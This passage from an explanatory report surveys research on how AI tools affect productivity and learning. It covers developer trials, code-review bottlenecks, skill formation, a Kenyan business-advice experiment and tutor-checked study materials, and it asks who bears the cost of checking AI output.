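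Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they presumably used it where it didn't help.
- They already knew the code very well.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew more about. That would be expected if people who can check an answer could have produced it with similar effort, although the researchers warn that such comparisons within a small trial are speculative. They also point out that AI might save a lot of time on unfamiliar code. Everyone in the trial already knew the code they worked on, whereas the novices who gained most in the reverse-engineering experiment had never seen theirs.

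### A second trial and a survey

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

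METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were dropping out of the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could do in two hours but would take a person twenty.

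Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each. If she submits all ten, the trial will show an average saving of 4.5 hours out of 20, or 22.5%. If she holds back the three that AI speeds up because she would hate to do them by hand, the trial will show no saving.

METR had cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have added to the problem. Time was also harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent (a system that carries out a whole task with little supervision) worked on the task. METR believes that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

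METR next published a survey instead of another trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how much difference AI made to their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast and that they produced between 1.4 and 2 times as much value with it, depending on how METR asked about value.

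AI can add less value than its speed suggests, because people use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of two days. AI hasn't saved her that time if she would never have built the display without it.

METR doubts that the gains are as large as people reported. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more of the questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

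### More code and longer reviews

The trials timed individuals, but teams write most commercial software, and someone else usually has to approve each change. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied what happened after the code was written, using records of about 300 million work events, including code changes, assigned tasks and calendar entries, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

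The researchers estimated AI's effect by comparing how each firm changed after adopting it with how firms that adopted it later, or never, changed over the same months. The comparison is fair if the firms would have changed in similar ways without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small pilots took, which had little to do with how fast a firm was growing.

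After firms adopted AI agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are bundles of changes sent for review. Earlier assistants, which mostly suggested code as people typed, had much smaller effects. The only statistically significant one was a 9% rise in commits, which are the small saved changes that make up a pull request.

Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects that firms completed, and found small increases that could be due to chance. For AI agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also checked whether tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a gain, and found no sign that they had.

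Reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, so each change used more of the reviewers' time. Reviewers left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The code may have been worse, or reviewers may have become warier of it.

### How review limits output

Chen and Stratton explain these results with a model in which AI affects both how fast people write code and how good that code is. When people write code faster, reviewers receive more changes. If those changes also need more correction, each one takes longer to approve, and much less of the gain from faster writing reaches the finished product.

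Extra review time can cancel out the time AI saves in writing code. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each change takes four hours to write and one to review, and AI cuts the writing to 3.2 hours. If reviewing still takes an hour, the total falls from 5 hours to 4.2, and the team finishes 19% more changes in the same time. If reviewing rises to an hour and a half, the team finishes only 6% more, and at 1.8 hours it finishes no more than it did without AI.

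This assumes that everyone on the team can review. If only a few senior people can, and they were already fully occupied, an increase in review time from an hour to an hour and a half per change means that the team finishes a third fewer changes, however much code the others write.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found the same pattern in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where people store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 20%.

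In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort. They estimate how easily one can replace the other, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage where the two count equally, the standard formula is then

output = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of AI-assisted work coming in and H is the human effort at that stage, both set to 1 at the start. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If A doubles and H stays at 1, output rises by 21%. However much further A grows, output can never rise by more than 26%, because the human half of the formula hasn't changed. The equal weights are an assumption made here for illustration, and the full model has several such stages in a row.

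Checking is only part of that human effort. People also have to decide what to build and prepare releases, and a developer with an agent may just write wordier code. The 741% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much useful work was held up in review. The study couldn't measure software quality directly, but it found that more new apps were appearing in app stores while total use of new apps did not increase.

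In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 of its developers and found that the company reached the target in the tenth month, with similar gains for junior and senior developers. The load on each reviewer doubled, and within months of the order, automated review covered more of the changes than human review did. The number of completed pull requests doesn't measure how many errors the automated reviews missed, and He and colleagues call it only a proxy for productivity.

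In a survey of about 200 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 69% thought line-by-line review could not keep pace with code written by agents. It also found that 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible, and 55% found changes hard to review when they were large or spread across several files. While 63% said they reviewed such code by comparing it with the requirements, only 38% said they relied on automated tests.

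### Learning a library with and without AI

All of this assumes that reviewers know enough to find the errors. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people still acquire that knowledge when AI helps them write the code. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Most had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct solutions to both tasks. Everyone could search the web. Afterwards, all of them took a quiz on Trio without AI.

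The programmers with AI scored about 50% on the quiz and those without it about 65%, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15%, although the paper gives it as 17%. The AI group took 23 minutes on average and the other group 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI did help people finish, since four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

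The quiz tested skills a reviewer needs, such as working out what code does and why it fails. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI had made more errors of their own, a median of three compared with one. In Trio, for example, a programmer has to write "await" before calling a function that may pause. If she forgets, Python warns that the function never ran. Someone who has puzzled over that warning will probably recognise the mistake in other people's code, while someone who pasted in a correct solution may never have seen it.

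The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
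| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. Those in the first three averaged 33%. Asking for explanations didn't take much time. The higher-scoring people took about 23 minutes on average and the lower-scoring ones about 24, mainly because repeatedly asking the AI to fix things was slow.

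These groups are tiny, and as with Yi's students, people chose their own way of working. Still, the table suggests that a programmer can learn enough from a correct explanation to answer questions without the AI, if she asks for one and reads it. People who also left the checking to the AI did worst.

The experiment took about an hour, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the quiz can't show what they remembered a month later. Participants also didn't review AI-written code, which would have measured their detection rate directly. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant did, because a programmer using an agent doesn't even have to work out what to ask.

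### Where future checkers come from

If junior programmers learn to check code by writing it, a firm that gives their work to AI may save money now and run short of reviewers later. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the "Missing Junior Loop" in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Their argument rests on a theoretical model of the whole economy, not on measurements. The model assumes that people have a fixed amount of time, so cheap AI output doesn't increase how much they can check.

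In the model, experience grows through study and practice and fades if people don't keep it up. With slightly different letters, the equation is

growth in experience = δ · E^γ · (W + σ·P)^(1−γ) − λ·X

E is time spent studying, W is time spent on routine work, and P is time spent practising in simulations. X is the experience people already have, and λ is the rate at which it fades. σ, between 0 and 1, is how much an hour of simulated practice is worth compared with an hour of real work. γ sets how much theory matters relative to practice, and δ sets the overall speed of learning.

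Because the model multiplies study by practice, more classroom time can only partly make up for lost work. If γ is one half, nobody uses simulations, and AI takes over three-quarters of the routine work, experience will eventually settle at half its old level, since the square root of one quarter is one half. In the model, the cost of a human check is inversely proportional to the checker's experience, so the same check would then cost twice as much. If people instead spent all the freed time in simulations half as useful as real work, experience would settle at 79% of its old level, and a check would cost about 26% more.

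These numbers are invented because the theory doesn't supply values for γ or σ. The evidence for the argument is indirect so far. Catalini, Hui and Wu cite research showing less demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI, but that doesn't establish that fewer people will become experts. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number of engineers at firms that adopted agents. However, their estimate doesn't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%, and firms could have shifted from junior to senior staff without changing the total.

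Shen and Tamkin's results support one step of the argument, that people learn less when AI does the work for them. But they also suggest that not every hour of work with AI is lost practice, because the programmers who asked about concepts did as well as those who worked alone. A junior programmer who questions an agent's code before approving it may be getting some of the experience assumed lost in the model.

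Firms could also use fewer human checkers if software did more of the reviewing, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied. Catalini, Hui and Wu reply that an AI reviewer will tend to miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. They assume in their model that this overlap is large. Researchers could measure the overlap for code by planting errors and comparing what human and AI reviewers catch.

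The three economists' preferred remedy is more and better simulated practice, some of it generated by AI. According to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a plain-language account of the model, this could compress years of experience into months. A programmer might practise by finding faults that somebody has hidden in working code. She would learn at once which ones she had missed, whereas a fault she misses at work may not surface for years.

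## Business advice in Kenya and study materials in a UK course: who does the checking

Software teams have reviewers, but people who ask a chatbot for advice mostly have to check it themselves. In a field experiment in Kenya, small business owners got advice directly from an AI and decided what to follow, and the weaker businesses earned less as a result. In a UK economics course, a tutor checked AI-made study materials before releasing them, and the weakest students seem to have gained the most.

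### A business adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafes, from May to November 2023. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly gave about half of them a GPT-4 adviser that they could message on WhatsApp as often as they liked. It answered most questions with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number for more detail on one. The other owners got links to ordinary business training guides, which hardly anyone mentioned afterwards.

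Both groups reported their revenues and profits three times before the adviser became available and four times in the two months after. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. As planned in advance, the researchers also looked separately at businesses that started in the top and bottom halves for performance. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version later published in Management Science, reports that low performers did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while high performers may have done more than 15% better. The loss is better established than the gain, which could still be due to chance.

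Low performers were not necessarily novices, because the researchers ranked businesses by revenue and profit, which depend on money, location and luck as well as the owner's knowledge. The experiment is therefore only a rough test of whether AI advice helps people who already know the subject.

### Similar advice, different choices

Otis and colleagues looked for an explanation in the messages. In their online appendix, they report that low performers sent a median of nine messages and high performers eight, and that both groups received a median of 15 suggestions. The two groups also asked about similar topics. The researchers trained software to predict whether an owner was a low or high performer, and it did no better than chance with either the owner's questions or the AI's answers.

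The owners did differ in the changes they made. Low performers with the adviser were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising. High performers with the adviser more often described something specific to their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet cafe or finding another source of power during blackouts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own account for managers, gives the further example of a car-wash owner who began selling cold drinks to waiting customers. The article attributes this difference to the owners' judgment, since everyone received both generic and tailored suggestions.

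A conversation in the appendix shows why such advice is hard to check. A milk seller from the lower half had raised prices after a supplier did, and customers were leaving. The AI suggested, among other things, giving a free litre to anyone who bought ten. Suppose the seller buys milk at 50 shillings a litre and sells it at 60. Ten litres normally earn a profit of 100 shillings. With a free eleventh litre they earn 50, so the offer reduces profit unless these sales at least double. Nothing in the suggestion is false, and a shop with a bigger margin might profit from it. To check whether it would help, the seller has to work out the margin and guess how customers will react.

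A fast-food owner from the upper half did some of this screening in the chat. The AI had suggested unusual dishes, and the owner objected that they would cost more to prepare and put off customers on low incomes. The AI then proposed cheap local ingredients and smaller portions. Two conversations aren't enough to show that the halves generally differed in this way.

The losses occurred even though the researchers had warned everyone given the adviser that its advice could be incorrect or unhelpful and encouraged them to think carefully about what to act on.

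The explanation from judgment is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it by exploring the data. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues instead attributed the losses to harder tasks. Among owners without the adviser, 55% of high performers mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of low performers. The adviser raised the low performers' share to about 53%, which made them more like successful owners in this respect. The explanation therefore holds only if discounts and advertising suited the weaker businesses badly, which the researchers did not measure directly.

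### Study materials with a tutor's approval

In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) explain results like the Kenyan one by the judgement burden, which they define as the expertise and effort a learner must supply to separate usable from unusable AI output before learning from it. The burden is heavy when the output varies a lot in quality and the learner has to sort it. If a tutor sorts it first, checking still takes effort, but the learner no longer has to do most of it.

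Weak students, like the statistics learners who reported few of their chatbot's errors, have the least knowledge to check with. They may also have less time and confidence. Dang and Nguyen therefore expected checked materials to help weak students most.

They tested this in a compulsory first-year economics course at a UK business school. The course has five weeks of microeconomics followed by five of macroeconomics, and one exam covers both, with 50 marks for each. In 2024/25, the macroeconomics lecturer put the slides, readings and exam guidance into Google's NotebookLM, which generates material from documents the user uploads. For each week's topic, NotebookLM produced a ten-minute podcast, a list of common questions with answers, and a study guide with a quiz.

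A graduate teaching assistant who taught the students' tutorials compared everything with the course documents. She checked, for example, that definitions matched the slides and that the documents supported the quiz answers. When something was vague or didn't fit the course, she changed the request or regenerated that part. The students got the materials with a label naming her and disclosing that AI had made them. Microeconomics had no such materials that year, and neither half of the course had them the year before.

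Each year had 85 students, or 170 in total. Their average marks were as follows:

| Year | Microeconomics | Macroeconomics |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24, no AI materials | 35.87 | 34.12 |
| 2024/25, AI materials for macroeconomics only | 34.26 | 34.85 |
| Change | −1.61 | +0.73 |

Dang and Nguyen assume that without the materials, macroeconomics marks would have fallen by as much as microeconomics marks did. Macroeconomics marks rose by 0.73 and microeconomics marks fell by 1.61, so the estimated effect is 2.34 marks out of 50. Most of that comes from the fall in microeconomics, so the materials may have done more to keep marks from falling than to raise them.

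The clearest change was around 30 marks, the boundary for an upper-second-class result, which many graduate employers look for. In macroeconomics, the number of students below it fell from 20 to 9, reducing their share by 12.9 percentage points. In microeconomics, the number rose from 6 to 16, increasing their share by 11.8 points. The reported improvement of 24.7 points adds these two changes together, which assumes that macroeconomics results would otherwise have declined as microeconomics results did. Without that assumption, the relevant figure is 12.9 points.

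The weakest fifth of students scored 8.9 marks higher than the comparison with microeconomics would predict, which accounts for about three-quarters of the average gain. The top three-fifths contributed almost nothing to it. Dang and Nguyen suggest this is because the materials covered definitions and standard models, while the highest marks required students to apply the models to unfamiliar cases.

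The average gain depends heavily on a few students. Without the five lowest scorers in macroeconomics in 2023/24, it falls to 1.56 marks and could easily be due to chance. The improvement at the upper-second boundary persists when they are excluded, at about 21 points.

### Other explanations for the students' marks

One earlier year of data is too little to show how much the gap between the two halves of the course normally varies. But the relative difficulty of the exam questions is unlikely to have changed, because the same examiner wrote the 2024/25 exam as a spare alongside the previous year's, before the AI materials existed.

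A more serious possibility is that students, who revised for both halves at once, spent more time on macroeconomics because it had new materials, and less on microeconomics. That would raise marks in macroeconomics and lower them in microeconomics, as in the table. The average mark for the whole exam fell from 70.0 to 69.1 out of 100. If the entire fall in microeconomics came from this shift in revision time, the materials gave students no visible gain overall.

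Dang and Nguyen reply that a shift in revision should have weakened the link between a student's two marks, but the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.48. That increase could be due to chance, and they accept that they can't rule out a shift in revision.

The researchers also had no group that received the same materials unchecked. The students got podcasts and quizzes that a tutor had checked, and quizzes help people remember what they have studied whether or not AI wrote them. The researchers say the first drafts were not good enough to release, but they don't report how many factual errors the tutor removed. If there were few, her corrections may have made little difference to marks.

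Her name on the label may also have helped by persuading students to use the materials. Records show that about 82% of the class listened to each podcast, but not whether the weakest students did. In interviews and feedback from 36 students, several said they were wary of AI until they saw that someone they knew had checked the work. One said that until then she had been half-listening for a mistake. Another said the label made him more critical, because he could stop asking whether the material was right and ask deeper questions.

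The same trust could become a problem if the tutor later had twice as much material to check and no extra time. Students would see the same label on work the tutor had checked only quickly. Dang and Nguyen recommend keeping a record of who checked what and when.

### Support agents and consultants

Dang and Nguyen also use the judgement burden to interpret two older workplace studies. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. The company introduced its assistant mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, well before ChatGPT. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that the agents could edit or ignore.

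With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, with increases of about 30%. The most skilled got slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that the developers trained the system on past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. It could also give no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic. Newer agents were therefore choosing from suggestions that already reflected the work of good colleagues.

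The agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. During outages that cut off its suggestions, they remained more productive than before they got it. But nobody checked each suggestion before an agent saw it, and an agent who sent a bad one could find out from the customer's next message, while the milk seller might need weeks to discover that an offer was losing money.

A newer, randomised experiment found a similar pattern but a different downside for experts. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave some of Alibaba's customer service agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Chats became faster and customers gave higher ratings, with the largest gains for agents who had been rated lowest. Customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days.

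Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back. The researchers think the assistant disrupted how these agents divided their attention among several simultaneous chats. When they used it, they spent more time away from the chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. Overreliance probably wasn't the cause, since they used the suggestions less than other agents did and were more sceptical of them. The detection rate can't measure this kind of disruption, which can happen even when people accept no errors.

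The main example of harm comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). About half worked on 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe, which GPT-4 could do well. Those given AI, the April 2023 version of GPT-4, completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. Consultants who had done worse on an initial test gained most.

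The others had to solve a business problem using company figures and interviews. The researchers had designed the problem so that people would get it wrong if they left too much to GPT-4. Some of the consultants with AI also received a short introduction to using it well.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time in minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |
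| Rated coherence of the answer | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with AI finished sooner, and their answers were more coherent but more often wrong. The introduction didn't reduce their errors and may have increased them. Consultants who used GPT-4 without the introduction saved about 7 minutes but were 13 percentage points more likely to be wrong. Under the cost condition, AI was worth using only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing 52 minutes (6.8 / 0.13). With the introduction, the limit was about 48 minutes. Bad advice to a client would normally do far more harm than that.

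These results only partly fit the judgement burden. Nobody checked the AI's output for the consultants with the shoe tasks either, yet the weaker ones gained most, as did the novice reverse engineers who had to judge AI summaries for themselves. People don't need much judgement when most of the output is good, so who does the checking should matter mainly when quality varies, which is consistent with Dang and Nguyen's definition. But because the definition has two parts, one or the other can easily explain almost any result afterwards.

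Some of the harm they cite may come from copying rather than poor checking. They describe an experiment in which school pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better in maths practice but worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that withheld answers largely avoided this harm.

None of these studies gave people the same AI output and varied only who checked it. Dang and Nguyen propose doing this by randomly giving some students checked materials and others the unchecked originals. A separate experiment could keep the content the same and vary only the label.

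### What a shared check costs

Producing and checking a week's materials took the tutor only about half an hour, most of it spent checking. Over the five weeks, that comes to about two and a half hours, or 1.8 minutes for each of the 85 students. These times are one person's estimates, and a harder subject could take much longer.

Suppose it took ten hours. Shared among 85 readers, that is still only about seven minutes each. If every student instead spent 20 minutes checking the materials, the class would spend more than 28 hours. In general, one shared check of C minutes takes less time than N separate checks of c minutes when

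N > C / c

With these figures, that means more than 30 readers, counting only people who use the material. About 60% of the class, 51 students, opened the study guides. If only they benefited, the ten hours would come to about 12 minutes per student.

An expert's check should also catch more errors. Suppose the materials contain 20 errors. A tutor who catches 80% leaves four, while a student who catches 15% misses 17. But all 85 students then get the same four errors, so comparing notes won't reveal them.

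Students could also share what they find. If ten students each caught 15% of the errors, and their chances of catching any one error were independent, together they would catch

1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80%

which is as many as the tutor. In practice beginners tend to miss the same things, so they would catch fewer. Someone would also have to decide which of their objections were right.

Under the argument from expertise, people must check an important explanation themselves, but the course suggests that somebody competent could do it for them. The students knew that the tutor had done the checking, and they could ask her about it. This gave them a reason to rely on her that the tenant doesn't have with her chatbot.

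Sharing the checking works best when many people use the same text. The Kenyan owners received an average of about 24 suggestions each, or roughly 7,700 in total. If a human adviser spent five minutes on each suggestion, screening them all would take more than 640 hours, or two hours per owner. Adding more owners wouldn't reduce the time per owner, because whether a discount makes sense depends on the shop. The adviser also couldn't safely save time by checking only the AI's lowest-confidence suggestions, since a sensible idea may still be wrong for that shop.

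An expert could still do some of the work for every owner at once, for example by writing one page on how to calculate whether a discount pays. In their article for managers, the researchers similarly suggest decision checklists, warnings about tactics that destroy margins, and human support for high-stakes decisions.

### When every reader repeats the check

Readers of a scientific paper repeat much of each other's checking. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, from May 2026, traces part of the problem to how papers present arguments. An author knows which evidence is meant to support each claim and what it assumes, but ordinary prose leaves many of these connections unstated, so every reader who wants to check the argument has to reconstruct them. This was already slow before AI, but the effort of writing a plausible paper used to keep some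 bad ones out. AI has greatly reduced that effort without reducing the effort of checking to the same extent.

The proposed remedy is a "blueprint", a map of how the paper's claims, evidence and assumptions are connected. The author makes it once and publishes it alongside the paper. Suppose that 85 readers each need three hours to check a paper, or 255 hours in total. If the author spends ten hours on a blueprint that cuts each check to one hour, the total falls to 95 hours. The blueprint saves time overall if at least six readers use it.

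These figures are invented, and the blueprint is still a prototype. Each reader also has to check whether the evidence supports the claims, since an author could ask an AI to draw a convincing blueprint of a bad argument. A blueprint therefore saves less work than the tutor did, because it shortens each reader's check but doesn't replace it.

Peer review is supposed to provide a shared check, with a few experts reading each submission before a journal or conference accepts it. But the same paper cites a report in Nature that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference. Someone who trusts a paper because it passed peer review may therefore be relying on reviews that no expert wrote.
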